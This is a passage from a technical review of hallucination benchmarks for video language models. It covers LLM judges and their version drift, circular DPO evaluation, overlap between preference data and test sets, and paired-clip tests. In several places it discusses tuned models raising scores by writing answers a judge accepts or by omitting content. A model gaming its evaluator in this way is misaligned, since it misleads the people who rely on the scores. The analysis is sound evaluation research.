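| New questions, references from captions | 34.40 | 63.65 | 71.98 |

The evaluation on the new questions is circular. The same version of ChatGPT chose the training pairs and judges the test answers, using the same scoring instructions. An answer counts as correct if it scores 3 or more, which is also the cut-off between preferred and rejected answers in training. The test therefore measures how often the model produces answers that this judge would mark correct, which is what DPO trained it to do.

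A little algebra shows when this is a problem. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are really right, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported accuracy is

$$A = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for the base model and the tuned model, the reported gain is the real gain multiplied by $s-f$. With $s=0.95$ and $f=0.15$, a real gain of 10 points is reported as 8. In this case, an imperfect judge understates the benefit of tuning, which is a fairly harmless error.

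But tuning can also change $f$. Suppose that 60% of answers are right both before and after tuning, but the tuned model writes its wrong answers in a way that the judge is more likely to accept, so $f$ rises from 0.15 to 0.35. Reported accuracy then rises by 8 points although the model has not improved. This is a particular risk for a model trained on the judge's own preferences. Using another judge from the same family removes only part of the risk, because related models may well accept the same kinds of wrong answer.

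In the table, LLaVA-Hound before DPO led Video-LLaVA by 29 points on the new questions but by only 3 on the older ones. Scores on the new test therefore depend heavily on something LLaVA-Hound learned before DPO, probably from the 900,000 GPT-4V captions, which resemble the captions behind the reference answers. DPO added about the same amount on both tests, 8.3 points on the new questions and 8.1 on the older ones. Since the older test uses different questions, different instructions and a later version of the judge, the DPO gain can't come only from fitting one rubric. It could still come partly from learning to write the kind of answers that GPT-3.5 models score highly, because both tests used a GPT-3.5 judge.

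On the new MSVD questions, accuracy rose by 6.65 points, but the average quality score only rose from 3.09 to 3.12. Each answer that climbs from 2 to 3 adds a full point, so the net gain in accuracy should by itself have raised the average by at least 0.067. It rose by less, so other answers must have lost points, for example by dropping from 5 to 4. The same happened on TGIF. One might expect this from training pairs that treat a 3 and a 5 as equally good. The model gave fewer answers that the judge considered bad, but overall quality did not rise comparably on these two datasets.

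One control helps separate the effect of the judge's labels from that of DPO itself. Zhang, Gui and colleagues also trained a version in which the reference answer was always preferred and the model's own answer always rejected, without scoring by ChatGPT. On new questions about videos from the training sources, this version's accuracy fell by about 3 points, while the version trained on judge-labelled pairs gained more than 9. The judge's labels clearly mattered, either because they identified better answers or because they taught the model to give answers that the judge scores highly.

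The older questions avoid the shared rubric but are a poor test of hallucination. If the reference answer is only "guitar", a judge has no evidence against an answer that adds a cheering crowd. Zhang, Gui and colleagues make this criticism themselves and add that some of the automatically generated questions are ungrammatical or nonsensical.

Many of these questions can also be answered from a single frame. *FreeVA* (Wu, 2024) gave an image model with no video training one frame per clip, and the model scored 68.9% on MSVD-QA. Video-LLaVA scored 71.8% with the same judge version. LLaVA-Hound-DPO's 80.7% is well above both, so it learned something beyond what the image model could do with one frame. But the improvement could come from better recognition of objects and scenes, or from answers that the judge accepts more readily, and the score gives little information about whether the model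 understands events and their order.

### The judge's version

Wu also warned that scores on these datasets depend heavily on which version of GPT-3.5 does the judging, and that the default version had changed over time without researchers taking this into account. Zhang, Gui and colleagues measured the effect by running three versions on the older questions:

| Version of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
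|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | 74.83 | 82.03 | 7.20 |
| 0613 | 62.65 | 70.75 | 8.10 |
| 1106 | 67.76 | 77.61 | 9.85 |

Changing the judge moved the untuned model's score by up to 12 points, more than DPO did under any of the three judges. The model scored higher before DPO with 0301 as the judge than after DPO with 0613 as the judge. This is another reason not to copy baselines from earlier papers, especially ones that don't name their judge.

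When a single version of the judge scored all seven models, they ranked in the same order whichever version was used. Rankings are therefore much safer than absolute scores. The size of a gain is less stable. On MSVD-QA, DPO gained 2.9 points under one version and 5.0 under another.

*SlowFast-LLaVA* cites Wu's warning and names its judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125. *LLaVA-MLB* (2025) used the same version the following year to stay consistent with earlier work. This keeps scores comparable but also keeps an old and fairly weak judge in use. Running the base model again under a newer judge would give comparable scores without relying on the old one, though it would require some extra computation.

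### What EventHallusion's judge ignores

A judge can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. In EventHallusion, the reference event that GPT-4o compares with a description is a single sentence, such as "A sheep is skateboarding." Zhang and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of their three groups of clips:

- For clips that show a rare event throughout, GPT-4o must decide whether the event in the description is consistent with the reference event.
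- For clips that mix common and rare events, it must decide whether the description mentions the rare one.
- For common events with misleading questions, it must decide whether the description is consistent with the reference, and answer "no" if it finds anything unrelated.

All three prompts tell GPT-4o to focus on events and actions, and add "Do not judge the description of specific object, environment, atmosphere, and so on." A model can therefore describe a crowd, a dog and a thunderstorm that aren't in the clip without losing credit. For mixed clips, it can probably also invent an extra event, provided it mentions the right one. The prompt for clips with rare events throughout is less clear, since a judge might decide that an extra event makes the description inconsistent.

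In one example from Zhang and colleagues, Video-LLaVA described a clip of a skateboarding sheep as a goat that carries a skateboard under its legs past a woman in a blue dress and then stops to eat grass. GPT-4o rejected the description because the animal in it was not skateboarding. If the description had put the goat on the skateboard, the woman in the blue dress would not have affected the verdict, whether or not she was in the clip.

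Only the third prompt penalises unrelated content, and the later version's description scores exclude the group that uses it. Even this prompt is of little use when the reference is very short. In the example for this group, the reference is "This person is frying food," and Video-LLaVA described a stir-fry with meat, vegetables and seasoning, added in several rounds. GPT-4o accepted this description, although the reference doesn't show whether the meat was real or invented.

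These scores therefore measure whether a model detected and reported an event. This is useful because a model that misses a woman falling off her board may well describe a smooth ride instead, but the scores test for omission more than hallucination. When PaMi-VDPO raised LLaVA-OneVision's description score, the tuned model's descriptions matched the reference events more often. The score doesn't show whether the model also invented fewer details.

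A better judge doesn't remove this limitation. Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026 and kept the official prompt, but they didn't run both judges on the same descriptions, so the effect of the change is unknown. It can't be estimated from published totals either, because the two papers' results must also differ on the yes/no questions, which don't involve a judge. For untuned LLaVA-NeXT-Video, Zhang and colleagues' yes/no score would give a total of 37.3% even if the judge had rejected every description, but Cai and colleagues report a total of 32.9%.

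### Counting inventions and omissions in ARGUS

*ARGUS* scores both what a caption invents and what it leaves out. It has 500 videos, each with a detailed human caption that averages 477 words. A model describes the video in detail, and GPT-4o compares its caption with the human one sentence by sentence. For each of the model's sentences, GPT-4o decides three things:

- whether it is a summary, a description of something visible, or an action;
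- whether the human caption supports it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined;
- which sentence of the human caption supports it, if any does.

Each contradicted or undetermined sentence costs one point. Supported actions cost nothing if they appear in the right order, and each pair of actions in the wrong order costs a tenth of a point. If an action is badly out of place, the scoring can treat it as unsupported instead, whichever makes the total cost $C$ lower. The hallucination cost is then

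$$100\cdot\frac{C}{(n-d)+0.1\,\dfrac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences in the model's caption and $d$ the number of supported actions. The denominator is meant to be the highest possible cost, so that long captions don't score worse just for being long. For the omission cost, the two captions swap roles, and GPT-4o checks whether the model's caption supports each sentence of the human one.

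The omission cost can show when a model hallucinates less because it mentions less, as may have happened with Bunny on AMBER. Suppose a base model makes ten claims about a clip, two of them false, and a tuned model makes only the three safest claims, all true. The share of false claims falls from 20% to zero, but five true claims are also lost. *ARGUS* points out that a test of hallucination alone would reward a model for writing nothing.

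The benchmark includes LLaVA-NeXT-Video both with and without DPO. The hallucination cost was 59% without DPO and 45% with it, the best result among 18 open models and close to GPT-4o's 44%. But the DPO version's omission cost was 85%, compared with around 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *ARGUS* interprets this as the model cautiously avoiding uncertain content. That is plausible, but the 85% alone doesn't show that DPO caused the omissions. The version without DPO would need to have a clearly lower omission cost.

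The 14-point difference in hallucination cost is also hard to convert into a number of false sentences, because the formula treats correct actions differently from other correct sentences. If four of a caption's ten sentences are unsupported and the other six describe scenery, the cost is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the other six describe actions in the right order, the denominator shrinks to 5.5 and the cost is 73%. A tuned model could therefore lower its cost just by describing more scenery and less action. For the same reason, an omission cost of 85% means that fewer than 85% of the human-written sentences were missing. Publishing the counts of supported and unsupported sentences would avoid this difficulty.

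Another problem is that undetermined sentences count against a model as much as contradicted ones, so a true detail that the human annotator didn't mention counts as a hallucination. This should happen less often with reference captions of nearly 500 words than with EventHallusion's one-sentence references, but a cautious model will still score better by leaving out minor details, whether or not they are true.

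Differences in caption length between models explain little of the results. Across models, average length had a correlation of 0.32 with hallucination cost, which could easily be due to chance with only 23 models, and 0.09 with omission cost. These correlations compare models that differ in many other ways, so they don't show what happens when tuning makes one model write less, or whether a judge prefers long answers. A direct test for that preference would be to give the judge a short and a long answer that state the same facts.

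### Judges that watch the video

A judge with access to the video wouldn't depend on what a human or GPT-4V chose to write down. Several research groups have built detectors that take a video and a text and estimate whether they match. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) tested four of these detectors on the VidHalLoc benchmark.

VidHalLoc has 2,000 items on 1,090 videos, divided equally among eight kinds of hallucination, such as wrong quantities, actions, order of events and camera movements. Each item has a true answer and a false one that differs in a single detail. For the overall score, as for VideoHallucer's pair score, a detector must accept the true answer and reject the false one, which random verdicts would do 25% of the time.

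| Method | Accepts the true answer | Rejects the false answer | Both (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 66.63 | 37.13 | 6.50 |
| PAC-S | 47.75 | 56.88 | 7.25 |
| Owl-Con | 67.50 | 59.25 | 33.13 |
| FIFA | 44.25 | 88.88 | 34.63 |
| GPT-5 | 83.63 | 92.75 | 79.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.25 | 84.63 | 83.63 |

The first four are the dedicated detectors, the best of which reached 34.63%. EMScore and PAC-S measure the similarity between a text and the frames. Changing one detail hardly affects that similarity, so both answers usually fall on the same side of the threshold. The percentages imply that PAC-S gave both answers the same verdict in about 90% of items, which is why it scored far below chance. Owl-Con is a video language model fine-tuned to decide whether a video supports a sentence. FIFA breaks an answer into facts and checks each one. It rejected most false answers but also more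 than half of the true ones, so as a judge it would report hallucinations in most answers.

These scores come from a demanding test. A detector that misses one changed detail may still recognise a description that is entirely wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may contain several errors. But comparing a base model with its tuned version requires measuring small differences. The tuned model might correct one action in an otherwise similar caption, and a detector like PAC-S would probably miss the change.

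General-purpose models did much better. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, which were not built as detectors, judged both answers correctly in about 80% of items, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, did so in 81.00%. These results are considerably better than those in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), where some video models overrated the answers they judged and only GPT-4o was reliable. In that study, combining several judges did not help significantly, even when the researchers chose them for their reliability.

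The newer models are still weak on some of the errors that matter most for video. Gemini 3 Flash judged both versions correctly for only 56% of the captions with a changed action, and GPT-5 did so for 36% of the captions with a changed camera movement. A judge that watches the video could therefore be quite reliable on objects but miss much of a change in how well a model describes events.

### Agreement between judges and with people

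Recent judges that read text agree with one another fairly well. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark with long answers about films, had three models decide whether each of 27,875 claims was asserted, contradicted or omitted in an answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 between pairs of judges. In *NEST*, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an agreement of 0.88 on a validation sample. Separating contradicted from omitted claims, as *LF-VideoQA* does, is also better than giving a single score, because it shows whether a tuned model corrected its mistakes or just stopped mentioning things.

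Agreement between models is only indirect evidence that they are right, since they can share the same mistakes. In *LF-VideoQA*, the two GPT-5.6 models agreed slightly more with each other (0.78) than either did with Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.73 and 0.71). The difference is small, but it is consistent with models from the same family sharing habits. This is a reason to choose a judge from a different family than the model that labelled the preference pairs.

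Comparisons with people are more informative. In a study for *ARGUS*, people agreed with the judge, GPT-4o, 91.26% of the time, and most disagreements concerned fine visual details. On a sample of 50 clips, replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.92. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and this result makes it unlikely that it ranked well because it favoured its own answers.

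An overall agreement rate can still hide the error that matters most for preference tuning, which is a difference in how the judge errs on the two models. If the judge is wrong about 9% of sentences from both the base model and the tuned model, and in the same way, the comparison remains fair. If most of its mistakes are accepting false sentences from the tuned model, the measured gain will be larger than the real one. To tell these cases apart, people would have to grade a few hundred answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would then compute the judge's $s$ and $f$ separately for each model.

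## Overlap between preference data and test sets

The judge that chose LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs also graded its new test questions. Training and test data can share other things too, and anything they share may raise a tuned model's score without improving its use of the recording.

### Four kinds of overlap

- The same clips. Suppose a preference pair describes a clip in which a cook adds pasta to the water and then salt. If the test asks about the order of events in that clip, the tuned model could recognise the kitchen from one frame and recall the answer.
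- Different clips from the same collection. If most how-to videos in a collection stop before the food is served, a model can learn to reject statements about serving. Two clips may also come from one long video and show the same people in the same room.
- The same question template or type of false statement. If the false statements in both datasets say that chairs and screens are making a sound, a model can learn that such objects are silent and answer without listening.
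- The same writer. If GPT-4V wrote the captions behind both the preferred answers and the test's reference answers, a model can gain by mentioning what GPT-4V usually mentions, including its mistakes.

Shared clips affect only the test items that use them, while the other kinds of overlap can affect every question. Testing a model without the video doesn't detect shared clips, because the model needs at least one frame to recognise a memorised clip.

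Datasets from the same source don't necessarily share any clips. *MMATR-X* (2026), a paper on remote-sensing images, sensibly treats the use of the same region or sensor as not contamination in itself. The more direct concern is whether test images, their labels or near-copies appear in the training data. Below, "leakage" refers only to shared items of this kind.

### Training sources and test sources

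In the table, "documented" means the researchers' own descriptions establish the overlap, and "likely" means their methods make it probable. "Not found" means the descriptions give no sign of overlap, and "not checked" means the researchers report no comparison.

| Training data | Test | Same clips | Same source | Same question form | Same writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs (WebVid, VIDAL, ActivityNet) | LLaVA-Hound's new questions on the same three sources | Not checked | Documented | Likely | Documented (GPT-4V captions) |
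| LLaVA-Hound's 17,000 pairs | VideoHallucer's time questions | Not checked | Documented (ActivityNet) | Not found | Not found |
| PaMi-VDPO's 10,000 examples (TemporalBench, LLaVA-Video-178K) | VideoHallucer, EventHallusion and three general tests | Not checked | Not checked | Likely for questions about time | Not checked |
| CounterVid's generated pairs | CounterVid's held-out questions | Not found | Documented | Documented | Documented (Claude) |
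| CounterVid's generated pairs | VideoHallu | Not found | Not found, though both are synthetic | Not found | Not checked |
| AVHBench's training set (VALOR, AudioCaps) | AVHBench | Not found | Documented | Documented | Documented (GPT-4) |

The ActivityNet cases are not proof of leakage. Zhang, Gui and colleagues call their tests on ActivityNet, VIDAL and WebVid "in-domain", but their description of the training data doesn't name an ActivityNet split. VideoHallucer's time questions also use ActivityNet clips, and only comparing video identifiers would show whether any of those clips are in the training data. Even if all of them were, they would make up only a fifth of the suite.

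Ding and colleagues trained PaMi-VDPO partly on the benchmark TemporalBench. A TemporalBench score would therefore mean little for their model, but they don't report one. It is unclear whether the clips from LLaVA-Video-178K, a large training collection, also appear in their five test suites, though comparing the video lists could settle this.

AVHBench takes its test clips from the test splits of VALOR and AudioCaps and its training clips from the training splits. This should prevent clips from overlapping within each dataset, but a clip in one dataset's training split could still be in the other's test split. The questions overlap much more, because the same GPT-4 pipeline produced the benchmark and the 87,624 training questions. People corrected about 20% of the benchmark's answers but checked none of the training set, so a model that learned the pipeline's mistakes would lose points on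 the corrected items.

Chaubey and colleagues' preference pairs for MoD-DPO overlap with AVHBench in the same two ways, through their source collections and their wording.

### How much overlap seems to matter

LLaVA-Hound's DPO gain averaged 9.4 points on the three familiar sources and 9.7 on the four others, so familiarity with the sources is unlikely to explain it. But the model had already trained on captions and questions from the familiar sources before DPO, so familiarity would have raised its starting score too. All seven tests also share a judge and GPT-4V's captions with the training data, so the comparison can't show the effect of using the same caption writer.

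Familiarity with a source did seem to matter earlier in training. Zhang, Gui and colleagues compared two versions of the model, both trained on the video captions. One then trained on questions about images and videos, the other only on questions about images. They scored almost the same on the familiar sources (66.1% and 66.0%). A clear difference appeared only on the other sources, where the version trained on video questions scored 56.5% and the version without them scored 49.3%.

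CounterVid's held-out questions share almost everything with the training pairs except the starting frames. Poppi and colleagues ran two controls that help to show what mattered:

- Fine-tuning on captions of the real source clips changed the held-out score by between −0.7 and +1.6 points, so familiarity with the original collection explains little.
- Their PaMi-VDPO version, which also trained on CounterVid's generated clips, changed the score by +1.6, −10.3 and +0.7 points for the three base models. Exposure to the generator's style is therefore not enough either.

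MixDPO gained 8.3, 8.4 and 20.2 points on the same questions. The answer format seems to explain a good part of these gains. When the model gave the order of actions as a list of numbers, MixDPO raised accuracy by 15.1, 27.3 and 48.1 points. When the model described the order in its own words, the gains were only 1.2, 1.9 and 7.8 points. A model that had become much better at following events should improve in both formats, although the scoring of free descriptions may be less sensitive to order.

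The tuned models' scores on VideoHallu changed by less than three points, which doesn't suggest a general advantage on synthetic video. But VideoHallu also includes questions on physics and common sense, which CounterVid doesn't cover.

AVHBench's training set provides the clearest sign of fit to one benchmark, though Kim and colleagues used it for ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. Before fine-tuning, Video-LLaMA answered "yes" almost every time. Afterward, it gained 26.4 points on AVHBench's sound questions and 29.0 on its sight questions. On multiple-choice questions from AVinstruct, another audio-visual dataset, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 43.6% to 44.2%. When Kim and colleagues first improved the connection between the audio encoder and the language model, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52.6% to 57.8%. Some of what the model learned transferred,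 but far less than its AVHBench scores suggest.

Overlap doesn't always raise scores, however. GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs for Ding and colleagues' DPO version and also judges EventHallusion's descriptions, yet that version's description score fell slightly.

### Audits of image datasets

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for test images in training data, using 20 splits of seven image datasets. They compared the images' CLIP encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. They counted two images as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or higher and as nearly identical between 0.95 and 0.98.

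All five datasets with separate training and test data had some leakage between the two, from 0.69% of test images in TextCaps to about 3.5% in ImageNet's test split. LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images, contained 1.8% of Flickr30k's images, about 4.6% of COCO's and ImageNet's, 9.6% of TextCaps' and 10.7% of OpenImages'. The true rates are probably higher, because the 0.95 threshold caught only 16% of the copies that Ramos and colleagues made by cropping, rotating, recolouring or otherwise altering images.

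They then tested a model trained on LAION on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It classified 67.65% of the 2,281 leaked images correctly, compared with 53.54% of the rest. Some of that difference may exist because images that spread across the web are easier to classify. If $r$ is the leaked share of the test and $A$ is accuracy, leakage raises the overall score by at most about

$$r\,(A_{\text{leaked}}-A_{\text{rest}})=0.0456\times 14.11\approx 0.64\ \text{points}$$

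so a large advantage on leaked images had only a small effect on the total.

The same arithmetic limits how much of a preference-tuning gain shared clips could explain. PaMi-VDPO raised LLaVA-OneVision's VideoHallucer score from 48.5% to 53.8%. If tuning made the model answer every pair with a shared clip correctly and changed nothing else, those pairs would have to make up about 10% of the suite to produce the whole gain, assuming they were of average difficulty. This limit doesn't apply to shared templates and writers, which can affect every item.

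Leakage can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images that also appeared in the training split, 778 of them with a different label. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, got 29% of those 778 right, apparently because it had memorised the training labels. A clip that appears in both the preference data and the test set could lower a tuned model's score in the same way if the preferred answer contradicted the test's reference answer.

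Official splits and identifiers are not always enough to rule out overlap. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which studies pathology slides, measures overlap both by individual case and by the institution that supplied the tissue. Overlap by institution was always higher, even where removing shared cases had apparently worked. The video equivalent would be different clips from the same channel or household appearing in both the preference data and the test set.

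The *MMATR-X* audit found 160 test images in the model's training data. The original dataset had duplicates across its training and test splits, and two later datasets contained the same duplicates because they kept the official split. Removing the 160 images lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points.

### How to audit a video or audio test

An adequate audit of a preference-tuned model would need these steps:

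1. List the original video's identifier and the start and end times for every clip in the preference data, any known earlier training data and the test. Match the identifiers, then check whether the time ranges overlap. Count different clips from the same video separately.
2. Search for near-copies by comparing several frames per clip, because a single black frame or title card can match by accident. Set the threshold using known copies, including cropped and re-encoded ones, and have a person check the matches. This check is essential for VIDHALLUC, whose designers deliberately chose clips of different actions that CLIP or SigLIP rates as very similar.
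3. Search the sound separately. Nearly half of AVHBench's clips have a soundtrack from another video, so the picture and the sound may match different training clips.
4. Replace the names of objects and actions in the questions with blanks and look for shared templates. Record how each dataset makes its false statements and which model wrote its captions, questions and reference answers.
5. Rescore both the base model and the tuned model without the matching items, and publish the result beside the full score. For paired probes, drop the whole pair if either question matches.

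Suppose a tuned model gains 5 points on 1,000 test pairs, 100 of which use a clip from the training data. If it gained 30 points on those 100, it gained only about 2.2 on the other 900.

The base model needs rescoring because it may have trained on the same clips. Ding and colleagues suspect that LLaVA-Hound's preference pairs overlap with LLaVA-OneVision's earlier training data, which they say may explain the small gains on general tests. Such exposure raises the base model's score but doesn't necessarily inflate the gain from alignment.

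Rescoring requires no new training. Ramos and colleagues would prefer that researchers remove leaked items from the training data, as *AVC-DPO* reports doing, and remove them from the test only if that isn't possible. Neither works for a template that every test question uses, since no questions would be left. Researchers would then have to reword the questions or have different people write new ones.

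### When training on the tested error is fair

Developers could reply that preference tuning is meant to target the kind of error being tested. To stop a model from reporting a bark whenever it sees a dog, they need preference pairs with silent dogs, and a good test also needs silent dogs.

The reply is fair if the developers claim only that this error became less common, the test clips are new, and the wording of the questions doesn't give away the answer. Asking the same question about a clip of a silent dog and a clip of a barking one would keep the wording from giving the answer away. The gain should also hold when the question template changes.

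CounterVid's preference pairs and VIDHALLUC's order questions both concern the order of actions, but VIDHALLUC uses real clips and its own question format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gained 7.8 points on these questions after training on the pairs, although some of the orders are guessable.

The reply is much weaker if the gain comes from something the developers didn't mean to teach, such as how to write a numbered list, which details GPT-4V tends to mention, or that chairs are usually silent. It also doesn't support a claim that the model hallucinates less in general, because that would require testing for errors that the preference pairs left out.

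## Controlled pairs and interventions on the input

The strongest test of grounding keeps the question fixed, changes only the content that decides the answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes too. For example, if the same question is used for clips of silent and barking dogs, the model can't guess the answer from the wording. It could still guess from the scene if the silent dogs are mostly indoors and the barking ones are mostly in gardens. If both clips show the same dog in the same garden, the model has to rely on whether the dog barks.

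Removing or shuffling the video only takes evidence away, whereas a clip that shows a different event has its own correct answer, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that something is odd. Researchers have made such clips by generating or editing them, and by choosing which part of a long recording the model receives.

### VidPair-Halluc

Real footage rarely offers two clips of the same place with different events. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, therefore generated the videos for their benchmark, VidPair-Halluc:

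- GPT-4.1 writes a story in three sentences, with a blank for the part that will vary and several ways to fill it. For example, a woman either chooses a dress or folds it.
- An image generator makes the starting pictures, and an image editor changes the foreground.
- A video generator turns each sentence into a five-second clip, starting from the last frame of the clip before.
- People discard pairs with drifting backgrounds, unclear events or visible artefacts.

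For questions about order, the second video is usually the first one played backwards. This keeps the frames identical, but the usual objection to reversed footage applies.

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos and 11,523 questions, of which 4,000 are yes/no. For pairs that differ in an object or action, the average background similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured similarity only on the first frame of each clip, so the figure would not reflect any later divergence between the backgrounds.

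The main yes/no score combines two strict counts. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly for both videos, and a video counts only if the model gets all its questions right. The totals suggest two yes/no questions per video, in which case random answers would score about 25%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Combined yes/no score | "Yes" answers above or below the right share (points) |
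|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 18.47 | −45.89 |
| LLaMA-VID | 18.79 | +49.75 |
| GPT-4o | 26.97 | +10.97 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 31.86 | +4.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.66 | +14.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.15 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.91 | +0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.84 | −0.86 |
| People | 74.32 | +4.37 |

VideoChat2 answers "yes" far too rarely and LLaMA-VID far too often, but they get almost the same low score, as they should on a paired test. The human score of 74% suggests that some of the generated clips or questions are unclear, so it is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

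In the results reported by Huang, Chen and colleagues, ThinkLite-VL, a model trained to reason, scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL on yes/no judgments (31.86 against 41.66), although they write that it consistently does better and illustrate this claim with maps of the models' attention. ThinkLite-VL did have a lower false-positive rate (33.40 against 48.71), but that alone doesn't make a model better at telling two videos apart.

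Most models also scored much lower here than on VIDHALLUC. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the controlled backgrounds, which may be part of the reason. But the two benchmarks also differ in their scoring and in whether the clips are real, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the background alone.

The VidPair-Halluc paper discusses three preference methods, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, PaMi-VDPO and VistaDPO. Its introduction says it will assess methods against hallucination, but its results include none of the three. Some of the 22 models it does cover probably went through preference tuning as part of their general training. VidPair-Halluc would be a good test of preference tuning, but its published scores don't compare any model with its own untuned version.

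### A large benchmark gain with worse pair accuracy

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hallucinations*, edited real videos, for example by making an object vanish halfway through. Their test has 600 pairs of an original and an edited clip. Both clips come with the same multiple-choice question but have different right answers, and the model must get both right. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of their data and compared the results with scores on EventHallusion:

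| Training data | EventHallusion | Both clips in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 33.5 | 52.8 |
| Original videos only | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| Edited videos only | 57.5 | 13.1 |
| Both | 49.0 | 70.6 |

The version trained on edited videos gained 24 points on EventHallusion but lost almost 40 on the pairs. Anyone who looked only at EventHallusion would pick this version. It probably learned to expect something strange in every clip. That would often lead to the right answer on EventHallusion, where many clips contain rare events, but to the wrong answer on the original clip in a pair. Huang, Wen and colleagues don't give separate accuracies for original and edited clips in this comparison, so this explanation is only a guess.

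Their training combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning, so the result isn't direct evidence about preference tuning. The EventHallusion baseline is also surprisingly low. Poppi and colleagues report 70.1 for the same untuned model, which suggests answer format or scoring contributed to the gain. Even so, the table shows that a hallucination score can rise substantially while the model gets worse at telling two versions of a scene apart.

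In a milder example involving preference tuning, Poppi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with PaMi-VDPO. Its VideoHallucer score rose slightly, but its score on their generated clips fell sharply. When they raised the share of preference pairs contrasting two videos from 50% to 90% in their own method, accuracy on order questions rose from 62.7% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.0% to 74.1% for InternVL3.

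### Replacing the evidence window in long videos

With a long recording, researchers can choose which seconds the model receives without editing the footage. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) did this for 2,522 questions on 227 videos from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records when the evidence for each answer appears. The median video lasts 26 minutes, and the median stretch of evidence lasts 10 seconds.

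Gong and colleagues tested three systems. Video-R1 is a single model built on Qwen2.5-VL, VideoMind has separate modules for finding the relevant moment and answering, and EVA is an agent that chooses which parts of the video to request. The researchers use "grounding" to mean finding the relevant moment, which is a narrower sense than dependence on the recording.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The random and off-target windows are as long as the correct one, and the off-target window comes from the longest stretch without evidence.

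| Input | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct window | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Window chosen by the system | 34.1 | 35.9 | – |
| Whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Random window | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| Off-target window | 27.2 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Correct minus random | 17.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |

The last row shows how much each system's accuracy depends on receiving the right evidence. The differences are far too large to be due to chance. But when given a random ten seconds out of 26 minutes, the systems still got almost two thirds as many answers right as with the correct window. Some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses, and others may rely on the wording of the question or the general look of the video.

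EVA and VideoMind were poor at finding the evidence. The windows they chose beat random ones by only 5.0 and 4.5 points, about a quarter of the possible gain. The window didn't have to be precise, though. When Gong and colleagues made the correct window two to eight times longer on a sample of 300 questions, accuracy stayed between 43% and 51%. At sixteen times the length, accuracy was about 39% for EVA and Video-R1 and 45% for VideoMind.

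Gong and colleagues also damaged the frames inside the correct window, which brought the total to 60,008 runs. Dropping half the frames, or replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the video, changed accuracy by at most about 5 points. The results only weakly support their conclusion that wrong evidence is substantially more harmful than missing evidence. With three quarters of the frames damaged, EVA lost 5.7 points when those frames were dropped and 6.7 when they were replaced. Only the second loss was statistically clear, but the two hardly differ. The best support comes from Video-R1, which scored 47.2% with half the frames dropped and 41.2% with half replaced.

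Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their main test measures wrong answers, not hallucination in the sense of unsupported content. CG-Bench labels 444 of the questions as hallucination questions, but the results above combine them with the rest. Gong and colleagues also tested only one checkpoint of each system, so they can't tell whether a difference between systems comes from the architecture or from the particular checkpoints.

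No two of these systems are the same model before and after preference tuning. The closest pair is Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1, but Video-R1's additional training used reinforcement learning, and the window experiment tested only Video-R1. Running Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same windows would at least have shown whether that training made accuracy depend more on the evidence.

### Hallucination benchmarks that disagree

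Before the window experiment, Gong and colleagues tested the three systems and two general models on three existing benchmarks. Higher scores are better on all of them except ARGUS, where lower is better.

| Model | VideoHallucer (both answers right) | ELV-Halluc (accuracy) | ARGUS (hallucination cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.58 | 8.1 | 55.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.58 | 14.2 | 51.19 |
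| Video-R1 | 42.58 | 15.2 | 66.15 |
| VideoMind-7B | 46.83 | 11.4 | 55.63 |
| EVA | 39.08 | 0.6 | 53.10 |

Video-R1 is the best of the five models on ELV-Halluc and the worst on ARGUS. EVA is the worst on VideoHallucer and ELV-Halluc but second best on ARGUS. The rank correlation is 0.4 between VideoHallucer and ELV-Halluc, 0.3 between VideoHallucer and ARGUS, and −0.4 between ELV-Halluc and ARGUS. Five models are too few for these correlations to mean much, but a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about Video-R1 depending on the benchmark.

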